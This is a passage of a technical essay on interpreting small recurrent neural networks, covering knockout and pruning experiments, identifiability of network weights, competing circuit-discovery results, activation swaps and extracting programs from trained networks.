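Keane's next attempt went back to the weights. Once a large number has arrived, the set of units above zero at each later step turns out to be quite stable. If that set is known, each update is just W_hh with the rows of inactive units set to zero, as in the Jacobian. Multiplying these matrices together gives a single matrix that carries the hidden state from the arrival of the later number to the end. The results depend on which number came first:

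| | Largest first | Second largest first |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue of the combined matrix, in absolute size | 0.76 to 1.05 | 1.37 to 2.91 |
| Variance in the output scores | 94–98% along three directions | 87–93% along one direction |

The eigenvalues suggest that activity roughly keeps its size or fades in one case and can grow in the other. Keane describes these as quite different dynamics. That is slightly at odds with the earlier comment that the main spiral had the same shape for both orders, and the thread contains no explanation of how the two fit together. Each pair of positions also has its own matrix, so ten positions need 90 matrices. It may be possible to compress them into one rule, but for now they are closer to a list of separate cases.

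### The other eleven units

ARC interpreted only five units because most of the other eleven have many substantial connections, so rounding a few weights to 0, +1 or −1 no longer gives a short formula for what each one computes. ARC also couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in its hand-built network, so the hand-built network shows one way to do the task but doesn't establish that the trained network does it that way.

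Even for the five units, the formulas are approximate, and ARC hasn't accounted for the error. If the weights into unit 2 were 0.98 instead of 1, the stored maximum would shrink by 2% at every step. A 1.2 in the first position would have shrunk to 1.02 when the tenth number arrived, so a tenth number of 1.1 would count as a new maximum. Unit 1 depends on four other units, so their errors affect it too, and the errors get worse for units further along the chain.

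A later ARC paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, describes a way to estimate the average output of wide, non-recurrent networks from their weights. The method beats running the networks on random samples, but only when their weights are random. Extending it to trained networks was still in progress. In an overview of the research programme that was online by June 2026, an ARC researcher wrote, speaking personally, that there wasn't yet a single non-trivial case in which they fully understood how to find the structure in trained weights.

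### Does a small network have a smaller core?

The 16-unit network has a single task, and everything it learned serves that task, so there is less reason to expect that only a few units matter than there is in a larger language network. In the language networks studied by Lakretz and colleagues, removing two or three of 1,300 units was enough to ruin long-distance agreement. But those networks had many other tasks for their remaining units, and the researchers scored only agreement.

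The 16-unit network may also have no units to spare. ARC's tidy solution takes 22 units, which suggests that 16 is a tight fit, although nobody has shown that 22 is the minimum. A network with so few units can't give each leave-one-out maximum its own unit, so units would have to share the work. The networks that Castellano and colleagues pruned from 12 units to 4 had units to spare because their task was so simple. Whether a network has spare units depends on how many it has relative to the difficulty of its task.

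The network may still have a small core made up of directions in the hidden state rather than individual units. Keane's matrices suggest that two or three directions account for most of the variation in the output, at least when only two numbers are present and their positions are fixed. A direction is a weighted sum of units, such as the sum of units 2 and 4, and it can include all 16. For example, if each of the 16 units held a sixteenth of some number and the readout added them up, the network would be using one direction. Keeping its top four units would preserve only a quarter of the number, and every unit would look equally important. Top-k pruning can find a core only if the core aligns with individual units, and most of this network's core apparently doesn't.

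These results all come from one trained network, and the claim that almost every unit matters is based on a single sentence about it. ARC has published five more networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points. Knocking out each of their units in turn would take little compute and would show whether almost every unit matters in them too.

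## What a knockout or pruning result can and cannot prove

Suppose such a scan finds that zeroing unit 9 lowers one network's accuracy from 95% to 60%. That is a causal fact about this network, on these test sequences, with unit 9 held at zero. Researchers usually want to conclude more, for example that unit 9 remembers where the second largest number was. Each step towards a conclusion of that kind needs a premise that the scan doesn't test:

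| Result | Tempting conclusion | Hidden premise |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing unit i hurts | The task needs unit i's signal | The harm comes from the lost signal, not from the inserted value |
| The task needs unit i's signal | Unit i stores the variable | The signal is that variable, not something else the task requires |
| Unit i stores the variable | Unit i computes it | No other unit had it first |
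| Silencing unit i does nothing | Unit i is unused | No other unit takes over, and the test covers the unit's job |
| k units are enough | The full network uses those k | The other units don't normally decide the answer |

### Where each step can fail

A unit that supplies only a constant breaks the first inference. Take a network that reads positive numbers and reports whether their total is above 1:

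```
new h1 = max(0, h1 + x)
new h2 = max(0, 1)
answer "yes" if h1 - h2 > 0
```

Unit 2 has a bias of 1 and no incoming weights, so its activation is always 1 and carries no information about the input. Zeroing it makes the network output "yes" every time. If half the test totals are above 1, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Replacing the unit's activation with its mean changes nothing, because the mean is also 1. The network needs the constant, but a bias of −1 in the readout could replace the unit.

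A unit can also be necessary for a task without storing the variable of interest. Suppose a network must remember whichever number arrives with a cue. If a unit relays the cue, knocking it out makes the network fail whatever the replacement value, because the network can no longer tell which number to store, yet the unit never held the number. To find out whether a unit stores the number, a researcher has to vary the number while keeping the cue fixed and check whether the unit's value changes.

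Knocking out a unit may not show whether it computes a variable or only stores it. Suppose unit 4 compares two numbers, unit 5 copies unit 4's value one step later, and only unit 5 feeds the readout. Silencing either unit for the whole run does the same damage, and recordings show the result of the comparison in both. The timing and weights indicate that unit 5 only passes the result on, since unit 4 has it one step earlier and unit 5 receives only unit 4's signal.

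A harmless knockout doesn't prove that a unit is unused. The best-known reason is that backup units may take over, but the test set may also be too narrow to show the unit's effect. In ARC's two-unit network, for example, unit 2 stores the first number only when it is negative, so zeroing unit 2 at the first step changes nothing if every number in the test set is positive.

The last inference fails when one part of a network overrides another. Suppose two tanh units, A and B, each settle near +1 or −1 to indicate yes or no, and the network's answer is the sign of A + 3B. A is right on 90% of inputs and B on 99%. B's term is always larger, so A never affects the answer. Yet keeping only A gives 90% accuracy, so A would count as sufficient under a retention test with a 90% threshold. Comparing mistakes would reveal the problem, because if the two units err independently, A alone repeats only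 a tenth of the full network's mistakes.

In this case, the retention test proves that one unit with these weights is enough to do the task at 90% accuracy. That is a fact about the task's difficulty and doesn't establish how the full network does it.

### Units and directions

All five inferences take it for granted that single units are the right parts to test. In a linear recurrent network, which has no activation function, they have no special status. If M is any invertible matrix, the new hidden state g = M h gives another network with exactly the same behaviour:

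```
W_hh' = M W_hh M^-1     W_hi' = M W_hi     W_oh' = W_oh M^-1
```

The rescaling of ReLU units is the special case in which M is diagonal and positive. Here M can also mix units. In the first network below, unit 1 keeps a running total of the inputs and unit 2 holds the latest input, which the readout ignores. The second network replaces the two units with their sum and their difference:

```
           first network       second network
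W_hh     [ 1   0 ]           [ 0.5   0.5 ]
         [ 0   0 ]           [ 0.5   0.5 ]

W_hi     [ 1 ]               [ 2 ]
         [ 1 ]               [ 0 ]

W_oh     [ 1   0 ]           [ 0.5   0.5 ]
```

Both networks output the running total for every possible input sequence, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell them apart. Given three inputs of 1, each outputs 3. Zeroing unit 2 throughout leaves the first network's output at 3 but lowers the second's to 1.75. Unit 2 is therefore idle in the first network and necessary in the second. Whether a unit is necessary depends on the chosen coordinates as much as on the computation.

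An activation function removes most of this freedom, because the tanh of a sum isn't the sum of the tanhs. A theorem in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* (Albertini and Sontag, 1993) shows how much remains for plain recurrent networks that have no biases, start from a hidden state of zero, and use tanh or a similar smooth, odd function. If two such networks give the same outputs for every input sequence, they have the same number of units and the same weights, except that the units may be in a different order and some may have their signs flipped.

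The theorem holds for generic networks, meaning all but a vanishingly small set. Every unit must have a nonzero input weight and a nonzero output weight, and no two units may have the same input weights or the same weights with every sign flipped. The inputs must also be able to drive the corresponding linear network into any state.

A single unit shows why the theorem is plausible. Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, which treats networks in continuous time, use a unit with input weight b and output weight c. For tanh, its output is

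```
c tanh(b x) = c b x - (c b³ / 3) x³ + ...
```

A linear unit has only the linear term, so its behaviour determines only the product cb, and weights of 1 and 2 work as well as 2 and 1. When a unit also has a cubic term, its behaviour determines cb³ too. Dividing cb³ by cb gives b², so only the sign of b remains undetermined.

The remaining changes are reordering units and flipping their signs. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) notes that reordering preserves the network's output with any activation function, while flipping signs requires an odd one such as tanh. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) points out that in a recurrent network, the rows and columns of W_hh must be reordered together. A network with n tanh units has 2^n n! equivalent versions, about 1.4 × 10^18 for 16 units. None of them mixes two units, so each unit keeps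 its knockout score in all of them. In a generic tanh network, unlike a linear one, a unit's score is therefore a property of the network.

The theorem doesn't imply that each unit holds one variable, because it concerns which weights produce a given behaviour, not what the units represent. Dividing the input weights in the two linear networks above by 100 and multiplying the output weights by 100 keeps every activation close to zero, where tanh is almost a straight line. Replacing the linear units with tanh units then barely changes the outputs. Given three inputs of 1, the first network outputs 2.9988 and the second 2.9982. Training that rewards only correct totals would therefore barely favour the network with one variable in one unit over the network that spreads the total across both.

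Larger activations make mixing harder but not impossible, and a ReLU network can also spread a variable across several units, as ARC's 16-unit network does with the running maximum. Barrett and colleagues review evidence that variables in both brains and artificial networks often lie along a few directions that each involve many neurons. In one study they describe, networks trained from different random starting points had different individual neurons, but groups of those neurons covered overlapping sets of directions. A knockout scan of such networks could give different results for individual units even if the underlying directions stayed much the same.

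### Different parts, same performance

Even when the parts are well defined, a network may contain many sets of parts that can do the task. Two papers from 2026 examine this in transformer language models and reach different conclusions. In both, the parts are connections between components (attention heads and feed-forward layers), not hidden units or recurrent weights.

In May 2026, Chen, Jin and colleagues, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, set out to find sets that overlap as little as possible. Their main test used GPT-2 on sentences with two names, in which the model must prefer the name of the person who receives something. Gradient descent chose which connections to keep, and the experiment zeroed all the rest. A second search then added a penalty for reusing connections from the first:

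| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Connections kept | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy with only this set | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with everything except this set | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two sets shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of their union. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46, so the real overlap is roughly double that, but still very small. On all nine benchmark tasks they tried, pairs of sets with accuracies above 90% overlapped by 4% to 11%.

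Twenty searches on the two-name task produced sets averaging about 930 connections, and only 11 connections appeared in every set. This small overlap still suggests a common core, because twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no connections in common, and those 11 alone gave more than 90% accuracy. An exhaustive search among the 11 found three that together reach 86.7% accuracy. They form a chain from the input to the first feed-forward layer, from there to one attention head in a late layer, and from that head to the output.

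The full model doesn't depend on this chain. Cutting any one of the three connections breaks the chain, yet accuracy stays at 99.8% or higher. Cutting any two lowers accuracy to about 31%, so the connections must also carry signals that don't travel along the whole chain. A set can therefore be nearly sufficient on its own even when the full model can do the task without the route that the set provides.

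Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. If many connections each add a little to the answer, many different subsets will add up to nearly the same total, and small differences don't matter as long as the right answer still scores highest. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid mechanism among many, and that researchers shouldn't present it as the only one.

This variety probably arises partly because the searches use loose criteria. When Chen and colleagues used another method to find connections that do the two-name task, the least similar pair of results overlapped by 6.4%. When they required the connections to reproduce the model's whole output distribution, that figure rose to 34%. They suggest that this stricter requirement keeps connections unrelated to the task. It could also rule out shortcuts that produce the right name differently from the full model.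 The searches zero around 97% of the connections, so the remaining ones operate in states the model never normally reaches.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, published in June 2026, starts from a similar observation. Its experiments use five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, and the model must supply the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed control condition. Three searches for each model and condition gave the 75 circuits.

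The circuits for different bands looked different, and circuits for the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands. In the largest model, the average overlaps were 38.5% and 36.6%. The researchers then tested whether the differences had any function:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the connections found for only one band to those found for all five conditions | The gain on other bands is 81–97% of the gain on the original band |
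| Keep only connections found for at least three of the five conditions | At least 99% of the missing accuracy returns, in models above 70 million parameters |
| Test a circuit on fresh data for the same band | Accuracy is 99.0–101.7% of its original level, although repeated searches can share as little as 21% of their connections |
| Insert activations from one band's input into a run on another's | The output follows the inserted activations at least 94% of the time, in models above 70 million parameters |

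Different circuits can implement the same mechanism, because a search picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections, and small changes in the data alter which one it picks. As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and used direct ablations to confirm that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The tests behind the negative result did detect a functional difference in those six, which makes that result more convincing. Still, the tests could miss very small differences, and they didn't examine individual word positions or features within a component.

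The two papers, which share an author, Jingcheng Niu, conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues count sets with different connections as different mechanisms, and they point out that two such sets can distribute their connections very differently across layers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* counts circuits as different mechanisms only if they compute different things, so the two low-overlap sets in GPT-2 could still be two samples of one redundant computation.

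Neither result necessarily holds for a small recurrent network, which has far fewer subsets of units. But in a 16-unit network, an exhaustive test can settle the question by listing every sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. If there is only one, "the units that do the task" has a clear meaning under that intervention. If there are several, it is more useful to describe what they have in common.

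### Selective units and important units

Another common inference goes from what a unit responds to, to how much it matters. A unit that is active only for pictures of cats looks as if it must help the network recognise cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three non-recurrent image networks. They measured a unit's selectivity as

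```
selectivity = (m_max - m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest)
```

where m_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and m_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then silenced each unit and measured the rise in the network's loss.

A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. The correlation between the two was 0.095 in a network that recognises handwritten digits and −0.428 in one that classifies small photographs, where more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation. Morcos and colleagues concluded that trying to understand a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

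They silenced units by setting them to zero because, in their photograph network, setting them to their mean did more damage. Li and Janson found the opposite in GPT-2. One likely reason is that a selective ReLU unit outputs zero for most images, so the rest of the network often receives zero from it but rarely receives the mean.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted the result but objected to using overall accuracy as the score. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Silencing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Silencing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. The average hides such losses, just as it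 hid the singular unit in the LSTM of Lakretz and colleagues.

For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, silencing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates these drops somewhat, since some class will always do worst by chance, but chance doesn't explain a drop of 50 points on 200 images. Silencing the ten units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40%, while silencing random units had a negligible effect.

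Accuracy can also rise for some classes, as *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports for a larger image network when 10% or 25% of the filters in a layer were removed. These gains can offset losses in other classes, and the overall score hides both. Even for individual classes, a unit's selectivity only weakly predicts the damage from removing it. Barrett and colleagues put the strength of its correlation with the largest accuracy drop in any class at about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many weren't.

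Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablating a unit shows only what happens to a network that trained with that unit in place, not whether the network had to develop such a unit. To test this, they added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises selectivity. In one network, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of around 2%. In another, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by over 2%. Increasing selectivity made every network perform worse.

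A bedroom unit can therefore be necessary in the network that has it, although another network could learn to recognise bedrooms without one. The effect of a knockout may also depend on when in training the researcher does it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that silencing selective units did more damage early in training than later.

All these experiments used image networks. The best-known selective unit in a recurrent network is the "sentiment neuron", which a 2017 study found in an LSTM trained to predict text. Its activity tracked whether the text was positive or negative. Leavitt and Morcos note that a later attempt to silence it had ambiguous effects on the network's performance.

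### Lesions in brains, models and chips

Neuropsychologists had argued over similar inferences for decades. Their strongest evidence for separate parts of the mind was the double dissociation. If one patient can read concrete words such as "chair" but not abstract ones such as "truth", and another has the opposite problem, the explanation can't simply be that one kind of word is harder. The natural conclusion is that the brain has a separate module for each kind. By the same reasoning, the LSTM of Lakretz and colleagues has separate modules for singular and plural, because units 988 and 776 form a double dissociation.

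Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced the concrete-abstract dissociation in an artificial network that had no separate modules for the two kinds of word. The network learned to turn a word's spelling into its meaning through feed-forward and recurrent connections. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections hurt abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, so the lesions revealed only a difference in degree, but the usual reasoning would have inferred two separate systems.

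Chance alone can produce an apparent double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations came from the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose a researcher damages a network at random 1,000 times, and the difference between its scores on two tasks is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 lesions will hurt the first task at least 20 points more than the second, and about 23 will do the reverse, so picking one lesion from each group will give what looks like a double dissociation.

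A scan of hundreds of hidden units carries the same risk, so it matters how far the extreme units stand out from the rest and whether their effects recur on new test data. The risk is much lower for the number units that Lakretz and colleagues found than for two units picked only because they were the most extreme, since the number units stood out from all the others and had counterparts in other languages.

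In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried lesions on a device that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip used in several early home computers. In an exact simulation, they removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped some games but not others when removed.

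The transistors carry out small operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game depends on and another doesn't. Jonas and Kording therefore call it grossly misleading to draw the usual conclusion that a transistor only *Donkey Kong* depends on is a *Donkey Kong* transistor. The list of critical transistors is accurate, but it classifies them by game, when their real functions are arithmetic and control.

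If silencing a unit in a recurrent network ruins subject-verb agreement only when a noun stands between the subject and verb, the unit may encode grammatical number, or it may do something more general that only those sentences require. Testing the unit on other tasks that should also require grammatical number helps to distinguish these possibilities.

### The case for localising first

These criticisms limit what a lesion result means, but they don't make lesions useless, as several of the critics say. Plaut (1994) titled a commentary *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption*. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater argues that double dissociation isn't a reliable general method for uncovering structure, but particular deficits can still challenge particular theories and should be judged on their merits. Chen and colleagues likewise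 regard the circuits they find as causally relevant, even though none is unique.

Knockouts provide the strongest evidence when they refute a theory. A drop in performance is compatible with many accounts of what a unit does, but the absence of a drop is evidence against any account that predicts one. For example, cutting one link in the three-connection chain in GPT-2 shows that the intact model can manage without the chain, even though the chain's 86.7% accuracy alone would reasonably suggest that the model relies on it.

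Localisation also saves work, because nobody can study 1,300 units in detail but a researcher can study two or three. Finding only a few number units led Lakretz and colleagues to a prediction about nested sentences that they could check in an intact network. Zhou and colleagues make a similar case for image networks, where knowing which classes lose accuracy when a unit is removed gives a researcher a specific reason to look at what that unit detects.

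Some knockout results hold whether or not any individual unit has an identifiable role. Morcos and colleagues trained 192 image networks with varied settings and silenced units in random order. The networks that kept performing well with more units silenced also tended to be more accurate on new images, with a correlation of 0.914.

Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Small recurrent networks allow something closer to this than brains or game consoles do, because a researcher can train one on a single task and choose every input. But finding the second largest of ten numbers still involves storing, comparing and keeping track of time, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate the three.

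Jonas and Kording consider knowing where a function resides only the earliest step towards understanding. By one standard they discuss, someone understands a part if they can describe its inputs, outputs and the transformation between them well enough to replace it with an artificial substitute. A knockout can identify the part to replace, but building the substitute requires knowing what the part computes.

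## Tests that show how the located units compute

Knocking out a unit shows how much worse the network performs without that unit's signal. To find out what the signal represents, a researcher can change it to a different meaningful value and check whether the output changes as the proposed mechanism predicts. A match supports the mechanism because a damaged network can go wrong in many ways and would rarely give the predicted answer by accident.

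### Swapping activations

The usual procedure is to run the network on two inputs and transplant part of the hidden state from one run into the other:

```
run the source sequence to step u and record its hidden state
run the target sequence to step t
overwrite the chosen part of the target's state with the source's values
continue the target run from the altered state
compare the output with the one the hypothesis predicts
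```

Resample ablation inserts values from another run in the same way, but it scores only the damage.

The two linear networks that both output the running total of their inputs show why it matters which part is swapped. In the first network, unit 1 holds the total and unit 2 holds the latest input. In the second, the units hold the sum and the difference of those two numbers. Suppose the source run has received 2 and 4, the target run has received 1 and 1, and the target receives another 1 after the swap. If the swap transfers the source's total of 6, the target should output 7 instead of 3.

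| Network | Part transplanted | State after the swap | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | unit 1 | (6, 1) | 7 |
| Second | unit 1 | (10, 1) | 6.5 |
| Second | unit 2 | (3, 2) | 3.5 |
| Second | half the sum of the units | (7, 5) | 7 |

In the second network, half the sum of the two units is the total and half their difference is the latest input. Transplanting the total from one run into another changes both units to values that neither had in either run, so swapping single units between the runs could not have produced the same result.

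#### A count in a learned subspace

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such a variable in trained GRUs and LSTMs. The networks see between 1 and 20 items, then a signal, and must produce the same number of responses followed by a stop symbol. Two simple programs would do this:

```
up-down:  add 1 to a count for each item, subtract 1 for each response,
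          stop when the count is 0
up-up:    count the items and the responses separately,
          stop when the two counts are equal
```

The up-down and up-up programs also both track whether the signal has arrived. They give the same output on every ordinary run, so distinguishing them requires an intervention. Suppose the target run has seen 5 items and given 2 responses, and the source run has seen 8 items. In an up-down network, transplanting the count should lead to 8 more responses. In an up-up network, transplanting the item count should lead to 6 more, because the target has already given 2.

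Since the count may not lie in single units, Grant and colleagues use a method called distributed alignment search, which learns where to look. It rotates the hidden state with a matrix Q, swaps the first d coordinates and rotates back:

```
h_new = Q^-1 ( (I - D) Q h_target  +  D Q h_source )
```

Here, I is the identity matrix, and D has a 1 on its diagonal for each coordinate to swap and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent adjusts Q, but not the network, to make 10,000 training swaps produce the predicted outputs as often as possible. The score is the share of new swaps after which every remaining response and the stop symbol are correct.

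The networks with 128 hidden units gave these scores:

| Network and task | Up-down count | Up-up item count | Up-up response count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, separate symbols for items and responses | 94.6% | 48.1% | 41.7% |
| LSTM, separate symbols | 99.3% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GRU, one symbol for both | 37.0% | 25.0% | 40.2% |
| LSTM, one symbol for both | 95.8% | 86.0% | 80.1% |

Both kinds of network behave as if they count up and then down when items and responses have separate symbols. When items and responses share a symbol, the GRUs fit neither program well. A third program, modelled on how the GRUs' hidden states moved, reached only 58.1%.

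Grant and colleagues then replaced the rotation with any invertible linear map. In the GRUs that fitted neither program, the score for the up-down count rose to 99.1%, but the two up-up counts reached 97.4% and 98.1%. The more flexible map can therefore control these networks without showing which program they use. This is likely because the up-down count is the difference between the two up-up counts, so a linear map can convert between them. The third program scored lower, at 72.2% in a GRU from the separate-symbol task and 89.4% in one from the shared-symbol task.

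In an LSTM with 20 units, units 12 and 18 visibly tracked the count, but transplanting both produced the predicted behaviour in only 39.9% of trials, compared with 82.6% for a single learned direction in the same network. The errors had no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. Part of the gap may arise because the learned direction covers the LSTM's memory cells as well as its hidden state, while an old count could survive in a cell that transplanting the units did not change.

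Even in the GRUs that fit the up-down program, swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, so the stored count behaves more like a position on a scale than an exact integer.

Learning the map also weakens the test somewhat. Testing on new swaps rules out a map that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that controls the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. A good score is more convincing when rival programs score badly under the same kind of map, as they did in the separate-symbol task.

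### Assigning roles to groups of units

Swapping can also test several groups of units that are thought to work together. Lee, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained GRU networks to place a given word at a given position in *Exposing the Functionalities of Neurons for Gated Recurrent Unit Based Sequence-to-Sequence Model*. The network reads a line of text followed by the word and the position, then writes a new line one word at a time. It puts the word in the right place about 98% of the time.

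They proposed four roles and used three stages to find the units that fill each one. First, they trained a linear classifier to detect the role in the hidden states, for example by separating runs that must place a certain word from runs that must place another. If its accuracy exceeded 95%, they kept the units it relied on most. Next, because a classifier can use information that the network doesn't use, they discarded units with little influence on the output. They measured influence by moving each unit's value gradually from a baseline to its actual value and adding up the effect on the output. Finally, they replaced the values of the remaining units and checked whether this caused the predicted change.

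The table gives the results for networks trained on text from books:

| Role | Share of units | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing: hold the word until it is due | 15–25% | zero, one step before the word is due | accuracy falls to 20.0% |
| Counting: drift steadily towards a fixed end point | about 20% | their values from 1, 2 or 3 steps earlier | the word comes 1, 2 or 3 steps late in about 99% of cases |
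| Triggering: change sharply one step before the word is due | 15–25% | their values from that moment, inserted 1 to 4 steps early | the word comes early in 90–94% of cases |
| Outputting: give the word the highest score | about 20% | zero, just before the readout | accuracy falls to almost 0% |

When the network reads the position, it sets the counting units to a starting value, which is further from the end point for later positions. The units then move towards the end point at a nearly constant rate. Moving them back by the equivalent of three steps delays the word by three steps, as expected. Damage alone is unlikely to produce a delay of exactly the right length, so this result is much stronger evidence that the units count steps than a drop in accuracy would be.

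The evidence for the storing role is weaker. Zeroing those units is an ordinary knockout, so it can't show what they store. When Lee and colleagues replaced the units' values with those from the step before, accuracy stayed at 83.3%, which shows that the values are fairly stable but not that they encode the word. Copying in values from a run with a different word would test that directly, because the other word should then appear if the units store it.

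The gates explain how the triggering units act. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, a GRU unit computes

```
h_t = z_t h_(t-1) + (1 - z_t) c_t
```

where z_t is the update gate and c_t is the proposed new content. A second gate, r_t, sets how much each old value contributes to that content. To produce the word, the outputting units need a small z so that they take in new content, and the storing units need a large r so that the content includes the word. For the word "i", z in the outputting units averaged 0.067, so new content made up 93% of their next value. Masking the triggering units raised z to 0.410 and cut that share to 59%. It also lowered r in the storing units from 0.860 to 0.594.

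A unit's role depends on both the word and the time step. Each word has its own four groups of units, and Lee and colleagues examined 50 words. If each word's storing group contained 15% of the units and these groups didn't overlap, the network would need 7.5 times as many units as it has. Some units also store a word until it is due and then help to output it.

### Extracting a program

Swaps and role assignments test a mechanism that someone has already proposed. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, tried to get the mechanism out of the network automatically, in the form of Python code. Their method treats a trained recurrent network as a finite state machine, a device with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each input:

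```
find the smallest network that does the task without a mistake
change its coordinates to make the weights as simple as possible
group the hidden states into clusters, and label each cluster
    with bits or whole numbers
tabulate the next label and the output for each label and input
search for short formulas that reproduce the table
write the formulas as a program
```

The change of coordinates relies on the fact that a linear network's units can be mixed without changing the network's behaviour. It works fully only when the hidden-state update is linear.

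In a network that adds two binary numbers, one pair of digits at a time, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, enough to represent two bits. With c and d as the incoming digits, the method found these rules:

```
new a = 1 if an odd number of b, c and d are 1, otherwise 0
new b = 1 if at least two of b, c and d are 1, otherwise 0
output a
```

The program adds the way people do on paper, with b as the digit to carry. To add 3 and 1, the network receives the digit pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), starting from the right. The values of b are 1, 1 and 0, and those of a are 0, 0 and 1. In reverse order, the values of a give the sum, 100, which is 4 in binary. Michaud and colleagues also proved that the program adds binary numbers of any length correctly.

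The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to write programs from examples, solved 30. At least one network had reached 100% accuracy on every task, so the method's 30 failures came from the extraction. In some networks, noise put a few wrong entries in the table. Others stored information in continuous values instead of separate clusters.

The failures included the running minimum and the running maximum, although ARC could read a running maximum from the weights of its 16-unit network. ARC's network would be even harder for this method, because its inputs are real numbers and its hidden states need not form clusters.

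Grant and colleagues object that such methods find a program that reproduces the network's behaviour without relating it to the network's internal mechanism. This is only partly fair, since the program's variables come from clusters of hidden states. Swapping hidden states would provide the missing test of whether the network computes with those variables. If it does, moving the adder's hidden state from a cluster with b = 0 to the matching one with b = 1 should add a carry at the next digit.

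#### Successors

A November 2026 paper extends this approach to much longer computations. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, connect a small recurrent controller to a grid on which it can read, write and move. The controller learns from recordings of an expert program's actions, without seeing the expert's internal states. At each step it multiplies its hidden state by a matrix chosen by the symbol it reads:

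```
h_t = A[x_t] h_(t-1)
```

In one version, the columns of these matrices are probability distributions over the next state. Replacing each distribution with its most likely outcome turns the trained network into an ordinary finite state machine.

Controllers trained on 25 binary additions of numbers with at most three digits passed tests on numbers with up to 5,000 digits. Papazov and colleagues proved that the extracted machines match the expert programs for addition, multiplication and a universal interpreter, which can run any program. The proofs for the neural controllers need further assumptions about stability, which the researchers support with experiments. They designed these networks to be easy to convert, and they already knew the target programs. Researchers studying a plain ReLU network trained on an ordinary task would have neither advantage.

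Two other papers from 2026 extract programs from transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* finds simple programs in transformers trained on single synthetic tasks, often when the models also handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. *Weights to Code* extracts readable programs from a special design called the Discrete Transformer.

### Predicting performance from the weights

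By ARC's stricter standard, an explanation of a network should let a reader work out the network's accuracy from its weights. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. It must come from reasoning about the network's structure rather than from running the network on random samples, which is the usual way to measure accuracy.

The trained version of the two-unit network is the clearest success. It has 10 weights, and it picks the wrong one of its two numbers about once in 13,000 tries. After rescaling the units so that their input weights are +1 and −1, suppose the first number is positive. The units then end at

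```
unit 1 = max(0, x_2 - α x_1)          α is at most 1
unit 2 = max(0, β x_1 - x_2)          β is at least 1

score for position 2 - score for position 1 = q (unit 2) - p (unit 1)
```

where p and q are positive. The network should choose position 2 when x_2 is smaller than x_1, so this difference should be positive exactly then. There are three cases:

| Position of x_2 | Active units | Difference in scores | Answer |
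|---|---|---|---|
| above β x_1 | unit 1 | p (α x_1 − x_2), always negative | always right |
| below α x_1 | unit 2 | q (β x_1 − x_2), always positive | always right |
| in between | both | (pα + qβ) x_1 − (p + q) x_2 | right unless the numbers are nearly equal |

In the last case, the network switches its answer exactly at x_1 = x_2 only if pα + qβ equals p + q. In the trained network, these two sums agree to about 1 part in 2,048 (2^11). Three similar cases cover inputs whose first number is negative.

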